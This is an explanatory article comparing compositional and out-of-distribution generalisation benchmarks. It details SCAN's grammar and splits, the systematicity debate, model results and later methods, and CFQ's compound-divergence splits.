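# Benchmarks of out-of-distribution generalisation: SCAN, CFQ, gSCAN, COGS and WILDS compared

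## What an out-of-distribution benchmark measures

An out-of-distribution benchmark is a dataset for testing machine-learning models in which the test examples differ from the training examples in a way the designers chose. Most benchmarks keep training and test examples alike. Researchers introduce the difference to find out whether what a model has learned still holds when circumstances change.

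Five benchmarks of this kind first appeared as preprints between 2017 and 2020. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, in which a model must translate short commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a large set of questions about films, people and companies that a model must turn into database queries. gSCAN places commands similar to SCAN's in a visible scene, so the right actions depend on what the scene contains. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs English sentences with formal statements of their meaning and tests models on familiar words in new positions and on new sentence structures. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets of real images, texts, molecules and code, in which the test data come from new hospitals,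 cameras or users, or the score depends on the group on which the model performs worst.

### Training data, test data and the gap

A supervised model learns from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Its developers divide these pairs into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and a particular division is called a split. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the algorithm adjusts them to make the average error on this set small. The developers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set back until the end, because a model can do well on training examples by memorising them.

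For decades, researchers usually split data into training and test sets at random (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). A random split relies on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution ("i.i.d."). If x is an input and y its correct output, then p(x, y) is the same for both sets, and test accuracy estimates the model's accuracy on new examples from the same source. Models improved rapidly by this measure. On GLUE, a suite of English language tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year.

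Such scores don't show how a model gets its answers. In one task in the review by Hupkes and colleagues, a model must judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models did well on many items from the hypothesis alone, partly because crowd workers often used negation when writing contradictions. A random split cannot expose this shortcut, because the same habit appears in both the training and the test examples.

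An out-of-distribution benchmark deliberately makes p(x, y) differ between training and test. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), the difference can be in which inputs occur, in which output goes with an input, or in both. "Jump twice" means the same thing throughout SCAN, so only the inputs change. In real data, p(y|x) may change too, because two customers may write the same sentence about a product and give it different numbers of stars.

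In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the shifted examples, and the gap is the first minus the second, in percentage points. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy has a gap of 35 points. A weaker model with 80% ID accuracy and the same OOD accuracy has a gap of only 20 points, so the gap alone cannot rank models. The gap also isolates the effect of the shift only if the two sets of test examples would otherwise be equally hard.

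COGS uses a simple form of this layout. Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences from one grammar and divided them into 24,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for an ID test. They then generated 21,000 more sentences from separate grammars for the OOD test. The validation sentences are ID, so tuning a model on them reveals nothing about the shift. A benchmark can also supply OOD validation data, which reveals some information about it. Kim and Linzen trained each model five times with different seeds, the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples, because two runs of the same model can differ in OOD accuracy.

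### How models produce sequences, and how researchers score them

Researchers usually test sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another, on SCAN, CFQ and COGS. In Lake and Baroni's version, a network called the encoder reads the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, starts from that list and produces the output one action at a time, using each action as part of the input for the next. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct sequence and adjusts both networks. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, can also have an encoder and a decoder, but they process all the words together through attention, a mechanism that lets each position use information from every other.

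Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. In COGS, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and a smiling event whose agent is that cat. In CFQ, the target is a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of facts.

Exact match counts an output as correct only if the whole sequence equals the reference. If the reference is JUMP JUMP JUMP and the model produces JUMP JUMP, the output scores zero despite its two correct actions. The rule suits database queries, where one wrong symbol can change the answer, but it makes scores sensitive to output length. A model that gets each symbol right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, gets a whole 8-symbol sequence right about 92% of the time and a 48-symbol sequence about 62% of the time. Part of a drop in scores on longer outputs can therefore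 come from the ordinary accumulation of small errors.

### Recombining known parts

The expectation that a learner should handle new combinations of familiar parts came to machine learning from a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, which modelled thought with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Today's neural networks descend from these models. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind could not be such a network at the level of thought, though a network might implement thought at a lower level.

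Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry can be memorised without the rest. This learner lacks what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity, the connection between a speaker's ability to understand some sentences and their ability to understand certain others.

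Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the way sentences are built from parts. Suppose English allows a sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, in that order. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then a speaker who knows the rule can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". They argue that thought shows the same pattern, so mental representations must also have parts, and mental processes must depend on how those parts fit together. A connectionist network's output depends on its weights, which depend on which events went together in the past. Such a network may well handle all four sentences, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

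A related and older argument concerns productivity, the capacity to understand indefinitely many sentences with finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept it but prefer not to rely on it, because no actual person understands more than finitely many sentences, and their opponents rejected the idealisation needed to set that fact aside. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which most readers cannot understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the difficulty comes from limits of memory, and that people easily follow other nested sentences, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. The same disagreement applies to some benchmarks. Unlike a test on new combinations of ordinary length, a test on longer or more deeply nested sequences presupposes that a competent learner should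 have no fixed limit of length.

Benchmarks also differ from the original argument in what they can establish, because they record only outputs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table with four entries handles it perfectly but doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences rather than three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a system of representations. A perfect OOD score would therefore not provide the explanation they asked for, while a poor score suggests that a network lacks even systematic behaviour.

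How far to trust a good score depends on which examples the testers picked. In 2023 Lake and Baroni presented a network, trained on many small artificial languages, as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 randomly generated test strings from the grammar of the original evaluation and varied which word stood for which colour. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. It could learn a word for repeating an item between two and eight times, the range in its training data, but not one for repeating it once or nine times.

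*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defends networks of this type, arguing that people also follow rules imperfectly and that such networks capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the challenge was never to imitate people. They also doubt that people would fail as the network did, but this is a guess, because the participants in the 2023 study never saw the new strings.

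### Five abilities under one name

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) trace part of the controversy to the word "compositional". The principle of compositionality usually says that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they combine. This alone excludes nothing, because even a phrase book satisfies it if every sentence counts as a single part. Hupkes and colleagues therefore separate five abilities and propose a test for each.

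| Ability | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Systematicity | Puts together two words that the model met in training only apart from each other |
| Productivity | Trains on short sequences and tests on longer ones |
| Substitutivity | Replaces a word with an artificial synonym and checks whether the output stays the same |
| Localism | Compares the output for a whole expression with the output when the model has to process its parts separately first |
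| Overgeneralisation | Plants exceptions in the training data and observes whether the model applies the general rule to them anyway |

A model can have one of these abilities without another, and not all of them are plainly desirable. A local procedure works in arithmetic, where 14 − (2 + 3) keeps its value when 5 replaces the bracket, but it can mislead in natural language. Two tautologies are true in exactly the same circumstances, yet Peter may believe only one of them, so "Peter thinks that" can be true when followed by one and false when followed by the other. In the test of overgeneralisation, an error counts in the model's favour. A child who says "goed" for "went" has evidently picked up the rule for the English past tense, though the word would count only as a mistake in an accuracy score.

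SCAN tests systematicity with held-out verbs and productivity with longer action sequences. COGS also tests both, with new combinations and deeper nesting. The generated benchmarks mostly don't test the other three abilities, so a report that a model "fails at compositional generalisation" usually concerns one or two of the five.

On systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues caution that any model that gets a new sequence right must have built the output from parts by some rule, so it is more useful to ask whether its parts and rules are the intended ones. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that a model could fill the gaps in COGS's training data in many ways, and they explicitly choose to count the way that matches human language as correct.

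### A change of hospital, camera or population

Another line of research starts from how models are used in practice. A developer trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals, then sells it to other hospitals. Ecologists train a model on pictures from some camera traps (automatic cameras that photograph passing animals), then install new cameras elsewhere. Koh and colleagues call each source of data, such as a hospital or a camera trap, a domain. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from the training data, whereas in subpopulation shift they are present in different proportions. The usual score for subpopulation shift is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

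Accuracy on the worst group matters because a high average can hide poor performance on that group. If a model is right 95% of the time for 95% of users and 50% of the time for the remaining 5%, its average accuracy is still about 93%. Real classifiers of toxic comments have had this problem. Some gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" often occurs in abusive comments.

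Researchers had long studied shifts of this kind by creating them artificially, for instance by recolouring images of digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh and colleagues consider such datasets useful for controlled experiments but an unreliable guide to deployment. They cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

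The two lines of research also differ in the best score a model could achieve. In SCAN, CFQ and COGS, a fixed set of rules determines every correct answer, and the designers ensure that the necessary parts occur in training, so a learner that found the rules would score 100%. There is no such guarantee in WILDS, where a new hospital may prepare its slides in a way that no training hospital did. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that no model can withstand arbitrary shifts, so they include several labelled domains in each training set, hoping that a model can learn from them what stays constant. A gap of 35 points on SCAN therefore means that the model missed a rule whose parts were all in the training data, whereas the same gap at a new hospital may mean that the training data lacked what the model needed.

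## SCAN: held-out verbs and longer action sequences

SCAN contains 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 English words, and the answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Lake and Baroni kept the language this small so they could control which combinations a network is trained on.

### The grammar

Each of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone or take a direction, as in "jump left". Either "opposite" or "around" can come before the direction, as in "jump around left". "Turn" follows the same pattern but always needs a direction. These choices give 34 phrases. Each can appear as it is, with "twice" or with "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

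A few rules turn every command into actions. In the table, u is a verb or its action, and x and y are whole phrases or their actions. The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| u left | LTURN u |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN u |
| u around left | LTURN u LTURN u LTURN u LTURN u |
| x twice | x x |
| x thrice | x x x |
| x and y | x y |
| x after y | y x |

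With "turn" there is no further action to perform, so "turn around left" is just four LTURNs.

The command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" translates to 25 actions. "Jump around left" is LTURN JUMP repeated four times, or 8 actions, and "twice" makes 16. "Walk opposite right" is RTURN RTURN WALK, or 3 actions, and "thrice" makes 9. "And" puts these 9 actions after the first 16.

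Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent architectures on these commands. They combined three types of recurrent network with or without attention, one or two layers, five layer sizes and three levels of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. They ran each architecture five times per experiment. The best scores below are the highest of the 180 test averages, so they give a favourable picture of the networks' performance.

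When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, with 80% for training, the best architecture got 99.8% of the test commands right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still reached about 93%. This split is fairly easy, however, because the network only has to handle new pairs of familiar phrases. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every phrase in the test set had already occurred in training, eight times on average.

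### Longer action sequences

For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best average accuracy was 20.8%. The architecture that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8%. Nearly all its correct answers were among the shortest action sequences in the test set, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The commands it got right were eight or nine words long, like the training commands with the longest action sequences.

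A network can fail this test by stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni kept the decoder from ending a sequence before it reached the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explains much of the failure but not all. With this constraint, the network got 95.76% of the 24-action commands right but only 22.8% of the 48-action commands. Small errors adding up would not explain this drop. If every action carried the same independent risk of error, a network that got 95.76% right at 24 actions would get about 92% right at 48.

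A low score on the length split may reflect a missing combination of words as well as the length of the action sequences. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but needs 24 actions, more than any training command, so the training set contains no command in which any of the four verbs takes both "around" and "thrice". By a count over the grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands (80%) contain such a phrase, including every command of exactly 26 actions.

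### A verb that occurs only on its own

Lake and Baroni's best-known experiment tests whether networks can use a newly learned verb in longer commands, as a person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". In this split, the training set contains "jump" as a one-word command and every command without "jump". The test set consists of the roughly 7,700 longer commands with "jump". Lake and Baroni made the one-word command about 10% of all training presentations to ensure that the networks learned it. The best architecture got 1.2% of the test commands right.

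They then trained networks that saw "turn left" only on its own, never in a longer command, and the best score was 90.3%. This was easier than "jump" because LTURN also appears in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), and a network can learn from these where LTURN belongs. JUMP occurs in training only as the whole answer to "jump".

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, confirmed this explanation by redefining "jump" to mean WALK in both training and test data. The word was as isolated in the inputs as before, but its action now occurred in many combinations, and a transformer's accuracy became nearly perfect.

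The networks' internal representations also set "jump" apart from other commands. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. We should not expect a network that does not represent "jump" as similar to "run" to treat "jump twice" like "run twice".

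The score for "turn left" also makes the network's behaviour look more rule-like than it is. In a typical run, the network made 45 errors, all in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the first would almost certainly understand the second.

The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training set shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A learner could reasonably conclude that it never combines with other words. Lake and Baroni conceded that the test may be too opaque for a network, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They took this gradual rise as evidence that the network had not learned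 a rule, since a learner with the rule should need very few examples.

How quickly accuracy rises depends heavily on how one trains the network, though. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the experiment with attention and a validation set. Their network reached 58.2% after training on a single longer "jump" command and 88.0% after eight. They also list Lake and Baroni's scores for 8, 16 and 32 commands as 15.3%, 70.2% and 89.9%, which do not match the figures in Lake and Baroni's text.

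### "Around right"

The "jump" test requires a network both to work out what kind of word "jump" is and to combine it with other words. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, tested the second ability alone by withholding combinations of words that each occur often in training. A network that has seen "jump left", "jump around left" and "jump right" has enough information to work out "jump around right". "Jump around left" means repeating the actions for "jump left" four times, so "jump around right" should mean repeating the actions for "jump right" four times.

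They trained the architecture that had done best overall in the original study on four versions of this test.

| Missing from the training set | Accuracy on the missing commands |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 98.43% |
| every verb directly followed by "right" | 23.49% |
| every verb followed by "opposite right" | 47.62% |
| every verb followed by "around right" | 2.46% |

The network extended "around right" from three verbs to a fourth almost without error, but it could not combine "around" and "right" on its own. Seeing the pattern with one verb was nearly enough for it to handle the others, though it needed many examples. Accuracy on "jump around right" reached about 70% after 64 commands with another verb and peaked after 512. Loula and colleagues left out commands that used "turn" in the withheld pattern because these lowered accuracy, so the scores would be lower with them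 included.

Length cannot fully explain the failures, since the network also failed on commands as short as "run right". But length does seem to matter, because "opposite right", which needs two turns, was easier than "around right", which needs four. Some of the errors look strange for a system that follows rules. The network executed "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but on "walk around right" alone it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

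### Simple models and the reversed task

Bastings and colleagues object that a high score on SCAN need not show composition either. In most translation tasks, the next output word depends on the words already written, but a model can do well on SCAN without that information. It can move a pointer along the command, translate phrase by phrase and count repetitions.

To test this, they removed the connections that feed each action back into the decoder. Without them, the network still scored 100% on the random split. With "turn left" it scored 90.8%, against 59.1% for the intact network, perhaps because it could no longer learn accidental regularities in the action sequences.

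Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task to create NACS, in which the model receives the actions and must write a command that produces them. Several commands may be correct. For example, four LTURNs can come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so they accept any command that yields the right actions. The model also has to keep track of its own output, because it must continue with "and" if it has written the phrase for the first half of the actions, and with "after" if it has written the phrase for the second half.

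On a random split of NACS, the intact network scored 99.8% and the cut-down one 51.2%. With "turn left" withheld from training, the scores were 55.9% and 16.9%. So two networks can score similarly on SCAN, or even rank in the opposite order, and still differ widely on a task with the same grammar. The intact network was also better at translating between English and French.

The objection applies more to SCAN's easy splits than to its hard ones. A good score on the random split or on "turn left" is weak evidence of composition. On "jump", the intact network scored 12.5% and the cut-down one 0.7%, so a pointer and a counter are not enough to pass this test. Both networks scored 0.0% on the NACS version. The poor scores on "jump" still need an explanation.

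Bastings and colleagues also weakened Lake and Baroni's claim that the problem extends to translation. Lake and Baroni had added many copies of "I am daxy", paired with the French "je suis daxiste", to a set of English–French sentence pairs. Their network then correctly translated one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". Bastings and colleagues used attention and a validation set, and their network got 70.8% right.

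### Networks with the structure built in

Several groups later designed networks and training methods that could pass the hard splits. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) compared two of these methods with a standard recurrent network.

| Method | "jump" | "around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.03% | 0.0% | 7.71% |
| Separate syntax and semantics | 78.4% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
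| Meta-learning | 99.95% | 99.96% | 16.64% |

The method in the middle row comes from Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*. It was inspired by neuroscience, where some researchers think partly separate brain systems handle grammar and word meaning. The network has two streams. The semantic stream converts each word into a vector independently of the other words. The syntactic stream processes the whole command and computes how much attention to give each word for each action. The network then predicts the action from the semantic vectors alone, weighted by that attention. Since "jump" has the same semantic vector in every command, the network can learn its meaning from the one-word command and reuse it.

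When Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the semantic stream, accuracy on "jump" fell, which supports their explanation. However, the original model's results vary greatly between seeds. Over 25 runs, its mean accuracy was 78.4% and its median 91.0%, so reporting only the median makes it look much better. An ordinary convolutional network, which reads a sequence through small overlapping windows, had already reached 69.2%, though Hupkes and colleagues note that its errors were not systematic. The separation of the streams also suits an unusual feature of SCAN, that almost every action comes from a single word. Lake doubts that such a symbol-by-symbol mapping would work in many other domains, and the 28.9% on "around right" suggests that it works for only part of SCAN.

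In 2020 Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed to treat compositionality as a kind of symmetry. Let f be the function from commands to actions, and let g be an operation that exchanges "run" with "jump" in a command and RUN with JUMP in an answer. SCAN's rules satisfy

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every command x. It makes no difference whether one exchanges the verbs and then translates, or translates and then exchanges the actions. Mathematicians call a function with this property equivariant. If a network is equivariant under this exchange by design, it cannot get "run twice" right and "jump twice" wrong. An exchange of "left" and "right" does the same for "around right". White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, later built a network of this type that outperformed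 the earlier equivariant ones on SCAN.

The designer has to specify which words are interchangeable. The training data don't establish that "jump" behaves like "run", so a high score shows that the network can use this knowledge once someone has supplied it. The symmetry also doesn't help with length, because exchanging words never turns a short command into a long one.

### Training on many small tasks

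Lake's own method uses meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks in order to learn new ones quickly, instead of building the grammar into the network's design. In each training episode, he randomly reassigned the four verbs to the four actions, so that "jump" might mean WALK and "run" might mean LOOK. The network received 20 commands with their answers as examples and had to answer 20 more. It stored the examples in a memory, and for each word of a new command it retrieved a weighted mixture of the most similar ones. Memorising that "jump" means JUMP did not help, because the verbs' meanings changed with every episode, although "twice" and "around" kept the same meanings throughout.

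At test time Lake fixed the weights and put only four examples into the memory, one for each verb with its original meaning. The network then got 99.95% of the "jump" commands right. Without a training signal that encouraged the network to use its memory, accuracy fell to 5.43%.

This experiment doesn't meet the condition of the original test, because the network could see "jump twice" with its correct answer during training. Lake withheld only the episode type in which all four verbs had their original meanings, and in 5 of the 23 remaining assignments "jump" still means JUMP while other verbs change. He fixed this in a second experiment, which added 20 verbs and 20 actions and never used "jump" to mean JUMP during training. Accuracy was 98.71%. This is much better evidence, although the network had still met "jump" in all kinds of longer commands with other meanings.

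Lake acknowledges that the network cannot handle truly new symbols, because every word and action must be familiar from training. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, add that someone has to supply a family of grammars close to the one in the test. This is easy for SCAN, whose grammar is known, but difficult for a natural language. The poor result on SCAN's length split (16.64%) also resembles the trouble that Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had with a ninth repetition.

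A method by Maxwell Nye and colleagues solved the length split. As Furrer and colleagues describe it, the network learns to write a symbolic grammar that explains the examples, and a program then applies that grammar to the test commands. The method scored perfectly on several of SCAN's splits. A correct written rule for "thrice" works equally well on 3 actions and on 24, so output length is no longer a problem. This is the clearest case of composition among these methods, but the training again relied on carefully constructed grammars related to SCAN's.

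### Changing the training data

Data augmentation adds artificial examples to the training set without changing the network. The best-known method of this kind on SCAN is GECA, by Jacob Andreas. Patel and colleagues object that it trains the network on longer commands with "jump", which the split was designed to withhold. In their view, a network that does well afterwards has not shown that it can generalise compositionally. The network deserves no credit for inferring these commands, but the augmentation method may deserve some, since it produced them without seeing the test set. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* that GECA helps less on SCAN's MCD splits than on its other tasks.

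Patel and colleagues added more verbs to the training data, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same rules as "walk". They removed other examples to keep the training set no larger than before. "Jump" still occurred only on its own in training, and the test set stayed the same. As the number of verbs grew, the accuracy of standard transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) rose until it was nearly perfect. About 2,000 training commands could be enough for a transformer, less than a fifth of the original number.

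This result suggests that the original 1.2% partly reflects how few verbs SCAN's training set contains. Only three verbs in that set show that a word which can be a whole command also combines with "twice" and "around left", which is little evidence for a general rule. With many more verbs, the networks' internal representations of "jump" were closer to those of the other verbs, which had not happened in Lake and Baroni's experiment. However, the extra verbs had to appear in many longer commands, and the networks still struggled when most of them appeared in only one.

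Lake had similarly given his standard network 20 additional verbs, but it scored only 12.26%. The number of verbs may explain part of the difference, since some of Patel and colleagues' experiments used 100. They also tuned the size of their networks for each condition and found that larger ones tended to memorise the training set. Networks of every size they tried were nearly perfect on SCAN's random split, so scores on that split did not reveal this effect of size.

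They also tested whether the same factor matters in COGS, whose training set contains 80 other verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns besides the held-out words. When they removed some of these other words but kept the number of training sentences constant, accuracy on new uses of known words fell. Part of the difference between SCAN and COGS scores therefore comes from vocabulary size.

In another experiment, they trained a transformer on 50 invented verbs and then continued training it on SCAN's original data. When they updated all the weights, the network did very poorly on "jump". When they froze the encoder and decoder and updated only the layers that represent individual words and actions, it was nearly perfect. The encoder and decoder already contained a procedure that worked for a new verb, but ordinary training on SCAN's three example verbs destroyed it.

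## CFQ: splits that maximise new combinations

On SCAN, networks failed almost completely with "jump" but did well with "turn left". Researchers could explain this difference afterwards but had no measure of how much recombination a split requires. Keysers and colleagues developed such a measure along with CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions). The measure gives a score to any split of a rule-generated dataset, so a program can search for splits with the highest possible score.

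CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, each paired with a query in SPARQL. Its generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

### From question to query

The questions draw on Freebase, a public database of facts. An easy question is "What did [Commerzbank] acquire?" and a harder one is "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" Keysers and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as M0 and M1 before training, so a network doesn't have to learn the database's identifiers.

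The generator combines four kinds of rules.

| Kind | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 211 | Build English phrases and, alongside them, a logical form (an intermediate statement of the meaning) |
| Knowledge | 194 | State facts that the other rules use, such as Freebase's name for a relation |
| Inference | 17 | Simplify the logical form |
| Resolution | 21 | Translate the logical form into SPARQL |

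To produce "Who directed M0?", the generator starts from the symbol for a sentence and picks grammar rules at random until only words and placeholders remain. One rule makes the sentence a wh-question, another divides it into "who" and a verb phrase, and others fill the verb phrase with "directed" and M0. In the logical form, "who" becomes the concept of a person, and "directed" becomes an event with a subject and an object. With the help of the knowledge rules, the inference rules identify the subject as a film director and the object as a directed film. They then remove the event itself, which leaves "a person who is the director of M0". The resolution rules turn this into a query:

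`SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE { ?x0 a ns:people.person . ?x0 ns:film.director.film M0 }`

This query retrieves every x0 that is a person and directed M0. The generator also records a graph of the rules it applied and which applications depended on which others.

Keysers and colleagues ran each query on Freebase to find real names that fit the question, and dropped questions that had none. For each yes-no question, they also made a version with the answer "no" and chose one of the two at random, so that the question's form would not reveal its answer. They then selected a sample of the remaining questions with many different rule combinations and an even spread from simple to complex.

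### Measuring how new the combinations are

In this method, an atom is a single rule, and a compound is a subgraph of the recorded graph, meaning several rules applied in a particular arrangement. Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and must answer "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The test questions combine the same atoms as the training questions into different compounds.

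A good split should have similar distributions of atoms in the training and test sets but very different distributions of compounds. If the atom distributions differed, a network might fail simply because some word was rare in training.

Counting compounds is complicated because even a short question contains many overlapping subgraphs. If one subgraph almost always occurs inside a certain larger one, counting both would count nearly the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give each subgraph G in a question the weight

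w(G) = max (1 − max P(G′|G)).

The inner maximum runs over the larger subgraphs G′ that contain a given occurrence of G, and P(G′|G) is the proportion of G's occurrences in the whole dataset that lie inside G′. The outer maximum runs over the occurrences of G in the question. If the most frequent larger subgraph contains 60% of G's occurrences, G has a weight of 0.4. If G never occurs outside that larger subgraph, its weight is 0. To keep the computation manageable, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* uses only the subgraphs with the highest total weights.

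They then compare training and test with the Chernoff coefficient. If p is an item's share of the training distribution and q its share of the test distribution, the coefficient is

C = Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ,

where the sum runs over all items. C is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The divergence is 1 − C. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

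A dataset with only two compounds, A and B, shows what this choice does.

| Training | Test | Divergence at α = 0.1 | Divergence at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100% A | 50% A, 50% B | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 100% A | 0.07 | 0.29 |

In the top row, the coefficient at α = 0.1 is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or about 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847, so the divergence is about 0.15. At α = 0.5 each term is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and the divergence is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. In the middle row, B never occurs in training, so its term is zero and the coefficient is just A's term, 0.5^0.9 = 0.536.

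A small share raised to the power 0.1 is still fairly large (0.1^0.1 is 0.79), but zero stays zero, so the measure penalises a test compound's absence from training much more than a change in proportions. The measure is also asymmetric, since a compound that occurs only in training adds little to the divergence (bottom row).

At a compound divergence of 0.7, at least about a quarter of the test compounds, by weight, also occur in training. If h is that share, C can be at most h^0.9, so C = 0.3 requires h to be at least 0.26. A divergence of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the test compounds are new, because it depends on the compounds' weights in both sets.

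### Building the splits

The program that builds a split starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds questions to each in turn. At each step it picks the question that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove a question, which helps when no single addition would improve the split. It chooses the first question at random, along with some later steps, so it can produce many different splits with nearly the same divergences.

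A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three such splits for CFQ, with compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71, and three for SCAN, at about 0.74. Each CFQ split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. The splits leave out part of the dataset because this allowed a higher compound divergence.

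Older ways of splitting the data give much lower compound divergence. When Keysers and colleagues put the CFQ questions with the longest queries in the test set, it was only 0.18. It was only 0.005 even when every test question had a pattern that never occurred in training. SCAN's "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit for an MCD split, so models' low scores on it do not come from new combinations alone.

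### Results without pretraining

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks from scratch: an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They ran each network five times on each split, with settings tuned on a random split.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
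| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

On CFQ, the networks' accuracy is 79 to 83 points lower on the MCD splits than on random splits. The LSTM did worst of the networks on CFQ's MCD splits but best on SCAN's.

The MCD scores are averages over three splits that differ greatly in difficulty. On MCD1 the networks scored between 29% and 37%. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) lists the universal transformer's scores as 37.4% on MCD1, 8.1% on MCD2 and 11.3% on MCD3, so its average of 18.9% is not close to its score on any one split.

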